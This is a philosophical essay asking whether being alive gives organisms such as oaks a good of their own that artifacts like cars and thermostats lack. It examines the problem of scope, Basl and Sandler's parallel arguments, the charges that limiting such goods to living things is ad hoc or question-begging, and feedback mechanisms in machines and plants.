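# Does being alive give organisms a good of their own that artifacts lack?

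## What is a good of one's own, and why do artifacts raise a problem for it?

An oak needs water and a car needs oil. Most people would say that drought is bad for the oak and that a dry engine is bad for the car, but environmental philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether both claims are true in the same sense. Many hold that the oak has a *good of its own*, meaning that things can be good or bad for the tree itself, and not merely for someone who uses or values it. Water would be good for the oak even if nobody had ever sat under it or known it was there. On this view, the car has no such good. Oil is good for the driver, who wants to get somewhere, and "good for the car" is a short way of saying that. The obvious explanation is that the oak is alive, but it is hard to say why being alive should matter here, and some of the features that come to mind first, such as having parts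 that serve an end, are ones that machines have too.

Ordinary speech gives some support to the idea that an oak has a good of its own. McShane (2019), in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, observes that people often call poison in the roots bad for an oak and don't seem to mean it metaphorically. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, is more cautious, since a speaker who says that watering is good for a tree could be projecting her own interests onto it. Speech can't settle the matter in any case, because people also say that certain paints are good for the inside walls of a house, an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1974) in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, and nobody concludes that walls have a welfare. Theories of human welfare don't help much either. As McShane notes, they increasingly rely on pleasures, preferences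 and other states of mind, which trees lack, so if water is good for a tree, something else has to explain why.

### Having an interest and taking an interest

Much of the debate is about *interests*. Something is in an entity's interest if it is good for that entity, so having interests is the same as having a good of one's own. In everyday English, "interest" also suggests attention or desire, which would rule out trees. Tom Regan separated the two meanings in 1976. Holm (2012) explains in *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* that "X is in A's interest" can mean that A is interested in X, or that X is good for A, whether or not A is interested in it. Neither implies the other. For example, a woman may want to smoke, knowing its effects, although it is bad for her body.

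The philosopher Gary Varner, who later built a theory of biological interests, gave the standard example of having an interest in something without taking an interest in it. Jane takes an interest in vitamin C when she reads an article about it, comes to believe that it is good for her, and sets out to buy some tablets. If brain damage then leaves her unable to be aware that vitamin C exists or that it affects her health, she can no longer take an interest in it, but it seems reasonable to say that she still has one.

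How far does this get the oak? Some of the way. It shows that a thing can be good for someone who cannot form any thought of it, so the tree's ignorance of water is no objection by itself. But Jane presumably still feels well or ill, and vitamin C affects which. A philosopher who ties all interests to feeling can therefore agree about Jane and go on denying that an oak has any interests at all. (Readers who go back to the older texts should know that Paul Taylor, one of the main defenders of plants, used "having interests" for the caring kind and kept "a good of its own" for the other. The disagreement with Regan is only about words.)

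A second distinction is between the question about the oak's good and the question of what anyone owes it. An entity is *morally considerable* if it has interests and moral agents should take those interests into account for its own sake. Kenneth Goodpaster gave the term this use in 1978, and Holm illustrates it with someone who wants to build a large garden shed that will cut off much of a cherry tree's sunlight. If the tree is morally considerable, the builder ought to take its interest in sunlight into account, but that interest need not weigh as much as his interest in having a shed. Goodpaster treated how much an interest weighs as a question about moral *significance*, and left it open when he argued about considerability.

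*Biocentrism* is the view that all living things, including those that feel nothing, are morally considerable. *Sentientism* is the view that only beings capable of feeling are, usually on the ground that only they have interests. Much of the disagreement is over the prior question of whether an oak has interests at all. Moosavi stresses that having interests is at best a necessary condition for moral considerability. Someone could agree that acid is bad for a fungus and still see no reason to care.

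### From functions to a good

If the oak's good cannot come from what the oak wants, biocentrists need another basis for it, and most have looked to how organisms work. Moosavi calls their reasoning the Function Argument. In its simplest form, the argument is that all living organisms are goal-directed, functionally organised systems and therefore have a good of their own.

A tree's roots have the function of taking up water and nutrients, and a fungus's spores have the function of landing on soil and growing into new individuals. Watering the tree helps its roots perform their function, and acid stops the fungus from performing any of its functions. So it seems we can say what is good or bad for each of them without crediting it with a mind or mentioning anyone's plans for it. Goodpaster pointed to plants' "obvious tendencies to maintain and heal themselves", Taylor described each organism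 as a centre of life that pursues its own good in its own way, and Jay Kantor wrote of self-regulating functions that preserve an organism's integrity. All three share the idea of *teleological organisation*, which means having parts or processes that are there for some end.

That idea does separate an oak from a rock. McShane describes how biocentrists drew the line. Breaking a rock in two by stepping on it changes the rock but does not make it worse off, because it had no stake in being one piece. Stepping on a plant may crush the vascular system that moves its water, minerals and sugars, and the plant may die. Unlike the damage to the rock, this damage interferes with something the plant's parts were there to do.

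The argument still has a gap, because its premise is about how organisms work and its conclusion is about what is good for them. To close it, a biocentrist needs to add the premise that whatever is organised towards ends has a good of its own. But cars are also organised towards ends, so this premise implies that they have a good of their own too.

### Feinberg, Singer and the car

Feinberg had raised the comparison with cars before most of the biocentrists wrote. He asked what kinds of being can have rights, and answered that only beings with interests can, partly because nobody can represent a being that has none. The Taj Mahal has no interests. Its custodians look after it for the sake of a nation's pride and art lovers' pleasure, not for its own welfare. Feinberg suspected that such things have no interests because they lack a "conative life", meaning any kind of wanting or striving.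 But his list of what would count as conative ran from conscious wishes to "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments". An oak has a direction of growth, so by that list it looks like a candidate for having a conative life.

A few pages later Feinberg used a stricter condition to deny that plants have interests. He argued that interests are made up of desires and aims, which presuppose something like belief, so a creature that cannot have beliefs cannot have desires or interests either. To account for talk of plants' needs, he distinguished two senses of "A needs X". It may mean that X is necessary for A to reach some goal or perform some function, or that X is good for A and A would be harmed without it. The first sense implies no value judgment and can apply to anything. A car needs gas and oil to function, but an empty tank does the car no harm. In Feinberg's view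 the oak needs water only in this first sense. Plants need things to perform their functions, he wrote, "but their functions are assigned by human interests, not their own".

This last claim is the weakest part of the case. Roots took up water long before there were people to assign them that task, and Feinberg's own example counts against him. Gardeners pinch off dead flowers before the seeds form so that the bush will bloom again. He took this to show that when people call such a bush flourishing, they mean that their own interest in flowers is being served. But he also described the gardener as frustrating the bush's natural propensity to produce seeds, and the bush would have no such propensity if the gardener's wishes had assigned it all its functions. Weeds raise a similar problem, because people say that weeds flourish when no human interest is served, and Feinberg had to explain this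 as irony or an animistic metaphor.

The requirement of belief, by contrast, does not depend on who assigned a thing its purpose. If interests are made out of desires, the oak has none, and the question is settled. A biocentrist will reply, as Regan does, that taking an interest in something requires belief, but nobody has shown that having an interest does. That reply is fair, but she must still say what else an interest could consist in.

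Peter Singer, the best-known defender of sentientism, made the comparison with a car in a form that is harder to answer. Sagoff, in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, reports Singer's view that only a being with subjective experiences can have interests "in the full sense of the term". On this view, saying that a tree has an "interest" in being watered means only that it needs water to grow properly, as a car needs oil to function properly. Holm cites the same comparison from Singer's writing of 1979. Singer's point does not depend on human beings having assigned the tree its functions, only on "without water the tree will not grow normally" and "without oil the car will not run properly" being statements of the same form. Anyone who thinks that lack of water is bad for the tree has to explain why lack of oil is not bad for the car.

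### The problem of scope

Grounding a good in functions or goals seems to give a good to too many things, which philosophers now call the *problem of scope*. In McShane's example, a car's lubrication system has the goal of keeping the engine from overheating, and its oil pump has the function of moving oil around the engine, much as a plant's vascular system moves water. Moosavi adds a chef's knife, whose blade is curved so that the knife can rock back and forth. Handwashing is "good for the knife", yet hardly anyone thinks that the knife benefits. Some critics extend the list to things that nobody designed, such as flames and hurricanes, which keep themselves going for a time.

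Most writers on either side treat such results as a *reductio*, or proof that the reasoning has gone wrong. Varner, who wanted to defend the interests of plants, said he would give up the biological part of his own theory if it implied that can openers have interests. One unwelcome result is that a can opener has a good of its own. Another, not equally bad, is that people ought to take that good into account when deciding what to do. The second result follows from the first only with the further premise that every such good matters morally. Biocentrists are more exposed to the second result than other people because many of them base the moral claims of plants on plants' interests.

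The early biocentrists answered that a car has a good, but not one of its own. According to McShane, they held that what is good for a car depends on how people want to use it or what state they want it to be in, whereas what is good for a plant doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. Most people would say something similar, but this answer leaves much to explain, because a car's engine overheats without oil whatever anyone wishes, and some living things were also designed by people.

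### Two parallel arguments

Living things of that last kind led John Basl and Ronald Sandler to set out the problem more exactly in 2013. They were writing about *synthetic organisms*, which people design and build, and which are therefore both organisms and artifacts. (An *artifact* is a thing made by people. Where nothing more is said, the word here means a non-living one, such as a car.) To find out whether synthetic organisms have a good of their own, Basl and Sandler first asked what gives ordinary organisms theirs. Their argument about organisms that feel nothing goes like this:

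1. Natural selection preserved the parts and processes of these organisms because of what they did for the organisms' ancestors.
2. If selection explains an entity's parts and processes in this way, the entity is teleologically organised.
3. If an entity is teleologically organised, it has a good of its own, and its organisation determines what that good is.
4. Therefore these organisms have a good of their own.

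The argument about artifacts follows the same path:

1. People selected the parts and processes of almost all artifacts because of what they do towards people's ends.
2. If selection explains an entity's parts and processes in this way, the entity is teleologically organised.
3. If an entity is teleologically organised, it has a good of its own, and its organisation determines what that good is.
4. Therefore almost all artifacts have a good of their own.

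The first premise of each argument is factual and hard to dispute. Flowers make nectar because nectar brought pollinators to earlier flowers, and a wheelbarrow has two handles about three feet apart because somebody wanted to push it. (The "almost" allows for things people make by accident.) Premise 2 comes from the *etiological account*, according to which the selection process that produced a thing, natural or deliberate, determines its ends. Basl and Sandler call Premise 3 the *sufficiency thesis*, and it supplies the link missing from the Function Argument.

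Both arguments rely on premises 2 and 3, so rejecting either premise to deny that the can opener has a good would also mean giving up the oak's good, or at least this explanation of it. Basl and Sandler see three ways to avoid this problem.

One option is to reject the etiological account of teleology. Some philosophers think this would be a serious loss, because they know of no other naturalistic account that gives a tree real ends in a non-arbitrary way, and without ends nothing determines what is good for the tree. Other philosophers dispute this and offer their own accounts.

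Another response is to reject the sufficiency thesis and say that a good of one's own takes teleological organisation plus something more. This addition must be a *relevant difference*, one that explains why the oak has a good and the car does not. Life is the natural candidate, but Basl and Sandler reply that naming it without giving a reason is ad hoc and begs the question. Sentientists can also take this route. For Singer the further requirement is experience, which dogs have and cars lack. Oaks lack it too, however, so this requirement doesn't help anyone who wants to show that oaks have a good of their own.

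The remaining option is to accept the conclusion that cars and chairs have a good of their own. Basl and Sandler do so, but McShane reports that they deny that artifacts' interests matter morally, which makes the conclusion somewhat easier to accept.

To choose among these, we need to find out which feature, if any, gives the oak a good of its own. Comparing the oak with other cases helps separate the features. The oak is alive, it evolved, and it is nobody's tool. A synthetic bacterium is just as alive, but engineers designed it, perhaps to make a drug. A chair has parts that serve an end, but it does nothing to bring that end about. A thermostat does act, in a small way, by switching the heating on and off to keep a room at a set temperature. No designer gave the parts of a candle flame a purpose, but its heat melts the wax that fuels it. A chance duplicate of a flower, an exact copy that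 formed by accident, makes nectar and attracts bees like any other flower, although neither natural selection nor a designer shaped it.

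## Why is it called question-begging to say that organisms differ because they are alive?

Most people, asked why an oak has a good of its own and a car has none, would say that the oak is alive. Basl and Sandler spend about a page on this answer. They admit that it has some intuitive appeal and then turn it down. Readers can easily come away thinking that they have shown life to be beside the point, but their reasoning is narrower than that:

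1. Organisms are alive, and cars, soda cans and phones are not. (Synthetic organisms are alive too, so if life is what counts, they belong with the oak.)
2. The reasoning that gave the oak a good of its own seems to give one to soda cans and phones as well.
3. Adding that only living things can have a good of their own removes this result.
4. If nobody gives a reason why life should make such a difference, the addition is "completely ad hoc and question begging".
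5. A reason would have to point to some feature of living things that artifacts lack.
6. The most promising features, which are also the ones biocentrists cite most often, are internal organisation and goal-directedness, and artifacts have these to the same extent as organisms that feel nothing.
7. So being alive does not explain why oaks have a good of their own and cars do not.

The charge of question-begging in step 4 is conditional, so it doesn't apply to anyone who gives a reason for the distinction. Steps 5 and 6 address whether anyone has given one, but step 6 covers only the most promising features, so the unqualified conclusion in step 7 is no more secure than that search. Basl seems to have continued to see it this way. His 2019 book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, argues that biocentrism is false, but according to Dunnington's review, it ends with four responses that biocentrists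 could still make. One is to find other arguments for separating organisms from artifacts.

Basl and Sandler also say that the difference between living and non-living things "appears not to be relevant". They probably mean that no step in their argument that the oak has a good of its own uses the fact that the oak is alive, so the same steps work for a thermos. It therefore looks suspicious to add life as a requirement only when the argument is applied to the thermos.

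Few biocentrists have rested their case on the word "alive" alone. Goodpaster (1980) came fairly close in *On stopping at everything*, a reply to W. Murray Hunt, who had suggested that inanimate objects have as good a claim to moral consideration as living things. Goodpaster answered that living things can intelligibly be said to have interests and inanimate objects cannot. He added that morality is closely tied to helping and not harming, and that these ideas don't apply where there is nothing to help or harm. His answer explains well why interests matter to morality, but it doesn't explain why only living things have them. (His remarks elsewhere about plants healing themselves go further.) The belief that living things and inanimate objects differ fundamentally is so common that Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, called it a "central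 dogma of environmental ethics".

### A true exception can still be ad hoc

"Ad hoc" and "question begging" are different complaints, although Basl and Sandler make them in one breath.

Schindler reports in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* that, on the most popular account, a hypothesis is ad hoc when its only support is the evidence it was introduced to deal with. By that standard, the claim that only living things have a good of their own is ad hoc if its only support is that it avoids the conclusion that can openers have interests. This is the obvious way to read the charge.

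Schindler, however, thinks the popular account is mistaken. In 1845 and 1846 the astronomers Adams and Le Verrier each proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. They had no other evidence for the planet at that stage, yet there is no sign that their colleagues thought the proposal ad hoc. A creationist, by contrast, might explain fossils as God's playful writing in stone, perhaps meant to test our faith. Every fossil found afterwards fits this hypothesis, so in a sense its support keeps growing, but it remains as ad hoc as ever. It seems that a hypothesis isn't ad hoc just because it lacks further support, and that gaining such support doesn't stop it from being ad hoc.

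Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, defines ad hoc solutions in a way that applies to philosophy as well as science. On his definition, a solution is ad hoc if it fails to diagnose how the problem arose, or if no good explanation backs it up, provided that one could reasonably ask for both. His example is the theory that all bread nourishes. In August 1951, at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. We could rescue the theory by saying that all bread nourishes except the bread in that village in that month. The exception is true, and any correct theory has to allow for it, but it is clearly ad hoc because it doesn't identify what was wrong with the bread. If we say that the bread contained ergot, we have a diagnosis, but someone who had never heard of ergot could still ask why it should stop bread from nourishing people. Adding that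 ergot is a poison answers that question, and hardly anyone needs a further explanation of why poisoned bread is bad for people.

The dispute about cars fits this pattern fairly well. Suppose someone says that whatever is organised towards ends has a good of its own, except cars, chairs and can openers. That is like excluding the bread of one village. "Except things that are not alive" is better, and resembles the answer about ergot, because it identifies something all the exceptions have in common. It also covers thermostats and candle flames. But we can still ask why failing to reach its ends is bad for a thing only if it is alive. The biocentrist has not yet given an explanation comparable to "ergot is a poison".

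If Smid is right about what makes a solution ad hoc, the charge is not evidence that life is irrelevant. A restriction to living things could be ad hoc and still true, as the exception for the village bread was. A biocentrist also cannot answer the charge by listing cases. A list with every oak, mushroom and bacterium on one side and every chair and thermostat on the other would fit her view perfectly, but however long it was, it would not explain why being alive makes the difference.

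She might instead reject the demand for a further explanation. Explanations have to end somewhere, and Smid's definition applies only where it is reasonable to ask for another explanation. Perhaps life is a stopping point, as poison is in the story about the bread. But she would have to argue for that, because people who ask why life matters don't appear confused in the way that someone asking why it is bad to be poisoned would.

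### Assuming what is in dispute

The complaint about begging the question is easier to judge with the biocentrist's argument written out:

1. Only living things have a good of their own.
2. A car is not alive.
3. Therefore a car does not have a good of its own.

The conclusion follows, and nobody disputes the premise that cars are not alive. If the argument is flawed, the flaw must be in how the biocentrist came to believe that only living things have a good of their own.

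Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's 1999 account of question begging places the fault in a person's use of an argument, not in the argument itself, which is only a set of premises with a conclusion. As Ritola (2009) explains in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, a person begs the question on this account if her belief in a premise depends on her belief in the conclusion, or on her reason for believing the conclusion. In Ritola's example, someone argues that Jones is a man who has never married and is therefore a bachelor. If she learned from the municipal registers that he never married, there is nothing wrong with this. But suppose she first decided that Jones was a bachelor because he looked like one, inferred that he had never married, and then forgot where the idea had come from. If she now offers the same argument as proof, in the same words, she is reasoning in a circle.

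"Only living things have a good of their own" works in the same way. A biocentrist begs the question if her reason for believing it is that cars would otherwise have a good, because her premise then depends on her conclusion. She doesn't beg the question if she can point to something about living that bears on whether things can go well or badly for an organism, even if her reason turns out to be a poor one. Fischer and Pendergraft (2013) propose a similar test in a paper about free will, *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?* They say an argument begs the question when the person who makes it has no reason to accept the relevant premise apart from already accepting the conclusion. The reason only has to make the premise plausible, not settle the matter. So the biocentrist has less to show than the word "completely" in Basl and Sandler's charge might suggest.

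Ritola also describes a rival, "objective" account, developed by John Biro, on which an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe the premise without first justifying the conclusion. How anyone actually formed her beliefs doesn't matter. If Basl and Sandler meant the charge in this sense, they would have to show that nobody could have grounds for thinking that life matters without first establishing that cars have no good. They don't show this, and presumably don't intend to, since they speak of what follows "if" no reason is given.

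An argument can have one of these faults without the other. Smid mentions the old joke explanation that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue", which is circular but not obviously ad hoc. Conversely, suppose someone believes that only living things have a good, and her reason is that a teacher she has cause to trust told her so. Her reason doesn't depend on any view about cars, so she isn't begging the question, but she cannot explain why life matters, and her restriction is still ad hoc.

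A biocentrist could also avoid looking ad hoc by saying that living things strive and machines only run. This may be the beginning of an explanation, but it begs the question if by "striving" she means acting for one's own good, because we would then have to know which things have a good before we could tell which of them strive. She could avoid this problem if she had separate grounds for her account of striving. Moosavi, for example, answers a complaint of circularity against her theory of functions by noting that philosophers of biology argue for it on grounds unrelated to whether plants have interests.

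### What would count as a reason

To answer both complaints, a biocentrist needs a feature that organisms have and artifacts lack. The feature must explain why being organised towards ends gives a thing a good of its own only when the feature is present, or her restriction of such goods to organisms will remain ad hoc. It also can't be just another name for being alive, because then we could ask the original question again in the new terms.

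Many features meet some of these requirements. Oaks are made of cells and cars are not, but it is hard to see why a thing must have cells to be harmed by an unmet end. Varner relied on the fact that natural selection produced organisms and not artifacts. This difference is real in most cases, but Moosavi objects that Varner never explains why it matters to who or what has a good. The capacity to feel would explain a great deal and is clearly distinct from being alive, but oaks lack it, so the biocentrist can't rely on it. Goal-directedness doesn't separate organisms from artifacts if Basl and Sandler are right that a thermostat is as goal-directed as a tree.

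Basl and Sandler treat metabolism as an example of life under another name. Organisms metabolise and computers don't, but they suspect that metabolising is no more than a minimal condition for being alive, so that anyone who appeals to it is begging the question again. They may be drawing this conclusion too quickly. Two features can belong to exactly the same things and still be different features. For instance, a triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, yet a geometry teacher can use the sides to explain the angles. Even if all living things metabolised and nothing else did, the charge of question-begging would depend on whether someone can explain why metabolism bears on a thing's good without assuming that life does.

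The requirements are also hard to meet together. If a feature has little to do with life, there is a fair chance that some machine has it or some organism lacks it. If it is closely tied to life, critics will suspect that it is only life redescribed. This helps explain how Basl and Sandler could get through the candidates so quickly, though it doesn't make the task hopeless.

Calling this answer question-begging assumes that some feature beyond being alive must explain why organisms differ from artifacts. Being alive is already a feature that organisms have and artifacts lack. Someone who thinks life matters in its own right will want to know why its importance must come from something else.

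### Singer's question about species

Singer had made a very similar demand in the 1970s, in defence of animals. Suppose that a human being and a pig are in equal pain, and someone says that the human's pain counts for more "because she is human". Singer thinks this is no better than "because he is white", since neither answer gives a reason why belonging to the group should affect how much pain matters. We could appeal instead to a trait such as reason or language, but infants and some people with severe brain damage lack these. If we choose a trait that every human being has, such as the capacity to suffer, pigs have it too.

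The biocentrist faces much the same difficulty, since machines tend to have the features that all organisms share. She can't easily dismiss the demand for a reason as a trick, because she makes the same demand when she asks sentientists why only beings that feel should have interests.

The two disputes differ in an important way, though. Everyone in Singer's argument agrees that the pig has an interest in not suffering, but they disagree over how much it counts. Singer can therefore start from the principle that similar interests deserve similar weight, and anyone who wants to discount the pig's pain owes him a reason. The dispute about the car is over whether it has any interests at all, so a person who denies that it has a good isn't discounting something she has already accepted. The case against her rests on the sufficiency thesis, together with the fact that cars are organised towards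 ends. The comparison with species therefore helps Basl and Sandler only if they have good grounds for that thesis.

One might also ask Singer why feeling should matter. He has a better answer than "because it is alive" or "because she is human", since almost nobody who has had toothache wonders why pain is bad for the person in pain. But this only explains why feeling is enough to give a being interests. Before a sentientist can deny that an oak has interests, he also has to show why nothing else could be enough.

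### The conviction that cars have no good

A biocentrist may feel that she is being asked to explain the difference too soon. She is more certain that a can opener has no good of its own than she is of any philosopher's theory about ends, and she is confident that an oak does have one. If both are organised towards ends, then such organisation isn't enough to give something a good of its own, and some other difference between them must matter, whether or not anyone can yet say what it is. Similarly, the people of Pont-Saint-Esprit could tell that something was wrong with their bread before they knew what it was.

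This is a respectable argument, and it need not be circular. Fischer and Pendergraft discuss a parallel case. G. E. Moore held up his hands and argued that since here are two hands, and hands are external things, there is an external world. Many philosophers have accused Moore of begging the question. Fischer and Pendergraft reply that he could see and feel his hands, so his belief in an external world was not his only reason for believing he had hands. The biocentrist can similarly reply that she thought can openers had no good long before she heard of the sufficiency thesis.

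Basl and Sandler can hardly object to treating intuitions as evidence, because they do so themselves. They call their own conclusion about artifacts counter-intuitive. And when critics complain that, on the etiological account, a flower would have a good but a chance duplicate of it would not, they reply partly that it is plausible that acid rain is bad for maples. If that intuition counts as evidence, so does the intuition that can openers have no good of their own.

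Fischer and Pendergraft also consider a stricter test, for readers who still feel that Moore has cheated. Moore would have had the same experiences if he had been a brain in a vat, so one might ask for a *contrastive* reason, which supports the premise and also counts against the rival possibility. Here the rival possibility is that can openers do have a good and people have failed to notice. Basl and Sandler suggest that, if this were true, people might be just as sure that can openers had no good. They think people resist the idea because they suppose they would then have to consider the good of artifacts whenever they decide what to do, which doesn't follow. They also think that, even after human beings had died out, it would be bad for our cast-iron pans to be left soaking in water.

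The conviction that can openers have no interests still carries a fair amount of weight as evidence. Moosavi finds it counterintuitive to give artifacts interests, whether or not those interests matter morally, and many people would agree with her. The fact that we call things "bad for the pan" is weak evidence against the conviction, because the phrase may mean only that the pan will rust and be no good for frying.

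But it is not evidence that life in particular makes the difference. Unlike a can opener, an oak is alive, grows, repairs itself, is made of cells, evolved, and was not made by anyone to be used. Any of these differences, or some combination of them, could be what matters. To tell which, we would need convictions about cases that have some of these features but not others. A synthetic bacterium is alive even though engineers designed it, and Basl and Sandler find it hard to see why we should deny that withdrawing its nutrients is bad for it. Readers who agree have some evidence that a natural origin is not what counts. But this case doesn't favour life over self-maintenance, because the bacterium has both. A machine that grew and repaired itself without being alive would be a better test, but few people have firm convictions about such a machine, and their answers might depend on whether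 they were inclined to call it alive.

The critic's best reply is therefore to grant that the conviction is evidence but argue that it establishes little. It supports the claim that some difference between organisms and artifacts matters, but it doesn't identify or explain that difference, so the restriction to living things would still be ad hoc. If a biocentrist never finds a satisfactory difference, she will have to give up one of her views, and it could be her view about organisms rather than her view about can openers. Many people who say that drought is bad for an oak will, if pressed, say they didn't quite mean it literally. Anyone who is surer that a can opener lacks a good of its own than that an oak has one has some reason to follow Singer and conclude that neither does.

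### Does the charge apply to Basl and Sandler too?

A bolder reply is that Basl and Sandler are guilty of what they complain about. They state the sufficiency thesis for any "entity" that is teleologically organised, but they support it by discussing organisms such as maples. The evidence of the maple fits two different principles:

- If an *organism* is teleologically organised, it has a good of its own.
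- If *anything* is teleologically organised, it has a good of its own.

Maples and bacteria fit both principles, but only the wider one applies to cars. To move from the narrower principle to the wider one, we have to assume that being alive, which all the supporting cases share, contributes nothing to the result. But the biocentrist and her critics disagree about whether it contributes anything.

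In *A timid response to the consequence argument*, McKenna (2023) makes the same type of objection in the debate about free will. He criticises an argument meant to show that if the past and the laws of nature determine everything we do, we are never free to do otherwise. The argument relies on a general principle of inference, and he contends that the instances one could offer for it without begging the question are not good enough. The sufficiency thesis has a similar problem, because all the instances that biocentrists accept are alive, and they dispute any that are not alive.

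Basl and Sandler's argument probably doesn't beg the question in the ordinary sense. They did not pick their principle to fit a prior belief that cars have a good of their own. They found that conclusion unwelcome and accepted it because they saw no better option. But Fischer and Pendergraft point out that an argument can be acceptable in general and still beg the question against a particular audience. If the only support for the wider principle comes from organisms, the argument gives a biocentrist who thinks that life matters no reason to accept the principle.

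Basl and Sandler have a good answer to the objection that their argument has only been shown to work for living things. They can say that they are explaining why acid rain is bad for a maple, not generalising from a sample of maples. Their explanation is that acid rain interferes with the maple's ends, and they give it without mentioning life. If ergot made the bread of Pont-Saint-Esprit harmful, we would expect it to make a cake harmful too, without separate evidence that cakes are like bread in this respect. Without some such presumption, we could refuse to extend any explanation to any new case. Maples have leaves, so one could just as well object that the argument had only been shown to work for things with leaves. It seems fair to ask anyone who wants to limit the explanation to things with leaves, or to living things, to say why.

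This would settle the matter if the maple's ends fully explained why acid rain is bad for it, but there are reasons to doubt that they do, and these don't depend on anyone's convictions about cars. In his later book, Basl defended the link between ends and interests by saying that it seems intuitively good for a thing to achieve its ends. Moosavi replies that this depends on the thing. Her eyes have the end of seeing, but she is the one who benefits when they see. An exercise routine may be meant to make someone fitter, but nobody supposes that the routine is better off when it succeeds. A heart pumps blood to send oxygen and nutrients round the body. This also helps to keep the heart going, but Moosavi doubts that we should call that a benefit to the heart. If these examples are sound, a thing doesn't necessarily benefit when its end is achieved. Something else must determine who or what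 benefits, and until Basl and Sandler say what it is, they can't assume that a car benefits from its oil.

The heart is just as awkward for the biocentrist. It is living tissue and has a function, so if it has no good of its own, then being alive and being organised towards an end are not enough to give something one, even together. She will say that she meant whole organisms, not their parts. That is sensible, but "alive" doesn't mean "a whole organism", so she now has to explain why a whole oak benefits from water when its roots, which are also alive and need water, do not.

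## Are organisms organised and goal-directed in a way that artifacts are not?

In 1986, Paul Taylor called an organism a "teleological (goal-directed) centre of life" that pursues its own good. This suggests why water might benefit the whole oak rather than its roots. Roots, leaves and bark each do something different, but everything they do serves a single tree. Moosavi reports that Goodpaster thought plants' tendency to heal themselves makes it difficult to deny that they have interests. In 1980, Kantor described self-regulating functions, including "homeostatic" ones, which keep some internal condition steady, such as the amount of water in a leaf.

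Taylor's phrase can't serve as evidence as it stands, because anything that pursues "its own good" must already have one. Goodpaster and Kantor, however, mention things that anyone can check without first deciding whether a plant has a good. An oak gradually grows new wood over the cut where a branch was sawn off, while a chair with a leg sawn off stays as it is.

Basl and Sandler reply that artifacts are as internally organised and goal-directed as organisms that feel nothing. The sawn chair looks like an easy counterexample, which raises the questions of what they mean and how much support they give for it.

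### The sense in which a chair is goal-directed

They measure neither feature and say only that they have already considered both, referring back to their argument about selection. In that argument, a thing is goal-directed if selection explains why it has its parts. A carpenter gave the chair legs because legs hold up a seat, and natural selection preserved roots because roots take up water. In this sense a chair is as goal-directed as an oak. But Goodpaster and Kantor were talking about what a plant does when it is cut or short of water, and a chair does nothing comparable.

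In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen remarks that Basl and Sandler discuss only briefly whether selection is enough for teleological organisation. He also thinks that biological functions benefit the organisms that have them, whereas the functions of artifacts need not benefit the artifacts. A watch, for example, gains nothing by telling the time. Many people will agree, but a biocentrist can't use this difference as a premise, because it is close to what she is trying to prove.

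Basl and Sandler offer even less support for their claim about internal organisation. A bicycle and a buttercup both have parts that work together, but the buttercup's parts also help to produce one another, so it is odd to describe the two as organised "to the same extent". This difference may not matter to whether the buttercup has a good.

### Functions without goals

Some of the confusion comes from conflating functions with goals, which philosophers of biology used to distinguish. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that one can sensibly ask what purpose a stag's antlers serve, but not what goal they are pursuing. He takes the point from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who reserved talk of goals for processes and behaviour, such as a salmon's journey back to the stream where it hatched.

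A chair, like the antlers, has a function. It can hold someone up well or badly, but it takes no steps towards doing so. The same is true of knives, soda cans and can openers. So if a biocentrist says that having a good requires goal-directed behaviour, and not merely parts with functions, she can exclude most of the artifacts that were counterexamples to her view without mentioning life. She still has to account for thermostats and computers.

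When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two usually coincide, but Okasha discusses a case from the philosopher Larry Wright in which they seem to differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day. Wright said that their goal is to keep the light around them at a constant level, which experiments with lamps can show, and that the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks Wright has the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but he accepts that the function can differ from the goal.

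Suppose someone puts a lamp over a tank so that plankton following the light swim towards a fish. The plankton are achieving their goal, but it would be strange to conclude that this is good for them. If we can learn what is good for them from anything here, it is from the function of the movement, which it is now failing to perform. A biocentrist can reply that goal-directed behaviour shows *that* an organism has a good, while its functions show *what* that good is. This view is possible, but she would need to explain why only things that pursue goals have a good if its content comes from functions.

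### Feedback in a torpedo and a leaf

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow (1943) described goals without referring to minds or evolution. They proposed to classify behaviour by how an object changes in relation to its surroundings, regardless of what the object is made of. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device failed, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

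Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought that only some machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose in its movements. A clock has a purpose for its maker, but its hands are not moving towards any final condition. People use guns to hit things, yet a gun will fire just as well at random. They called machines such as a torpedo that steers towards its target "intrinsically purposeful". The torpedo differs from the other machines because it uses *negative feedback*, which means that the size of its error at any moment controls what it does next, in a way that tends to reduce the error.

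They also found that the same description fitted failures. A machine that overshoots badly while chasing a moving light swings back too far, overshoots again, and misses after a series of ever larger swings. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, makes very similar swings when lifting a glass of water, and spills it.

A household thermostat set to 20 °C in winter shows how the mechanism works. Its sensor responds to the air temperature, and the thermostat switches the boiler on when the room cools to, say, 19.5 °C and off again at 20.5 °C. If somebody opens a window and the room cools to 17 °C, the boiler runs until the room has warmed up.

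A plant on a windowsill in the same room loses water through pores in its leaves. Each pore lies between two guard cells and stays open while they are swollen with water. As the soil dries, a hormone makes the guard cells lose water and go slack, so the pore closes and the leaf dries out more slowly. When somebody waters the plant, the guard cells swell and the pores open again. In both cases, a shortage of heat or water sets off a change that reduces the shortage or slows its growth.

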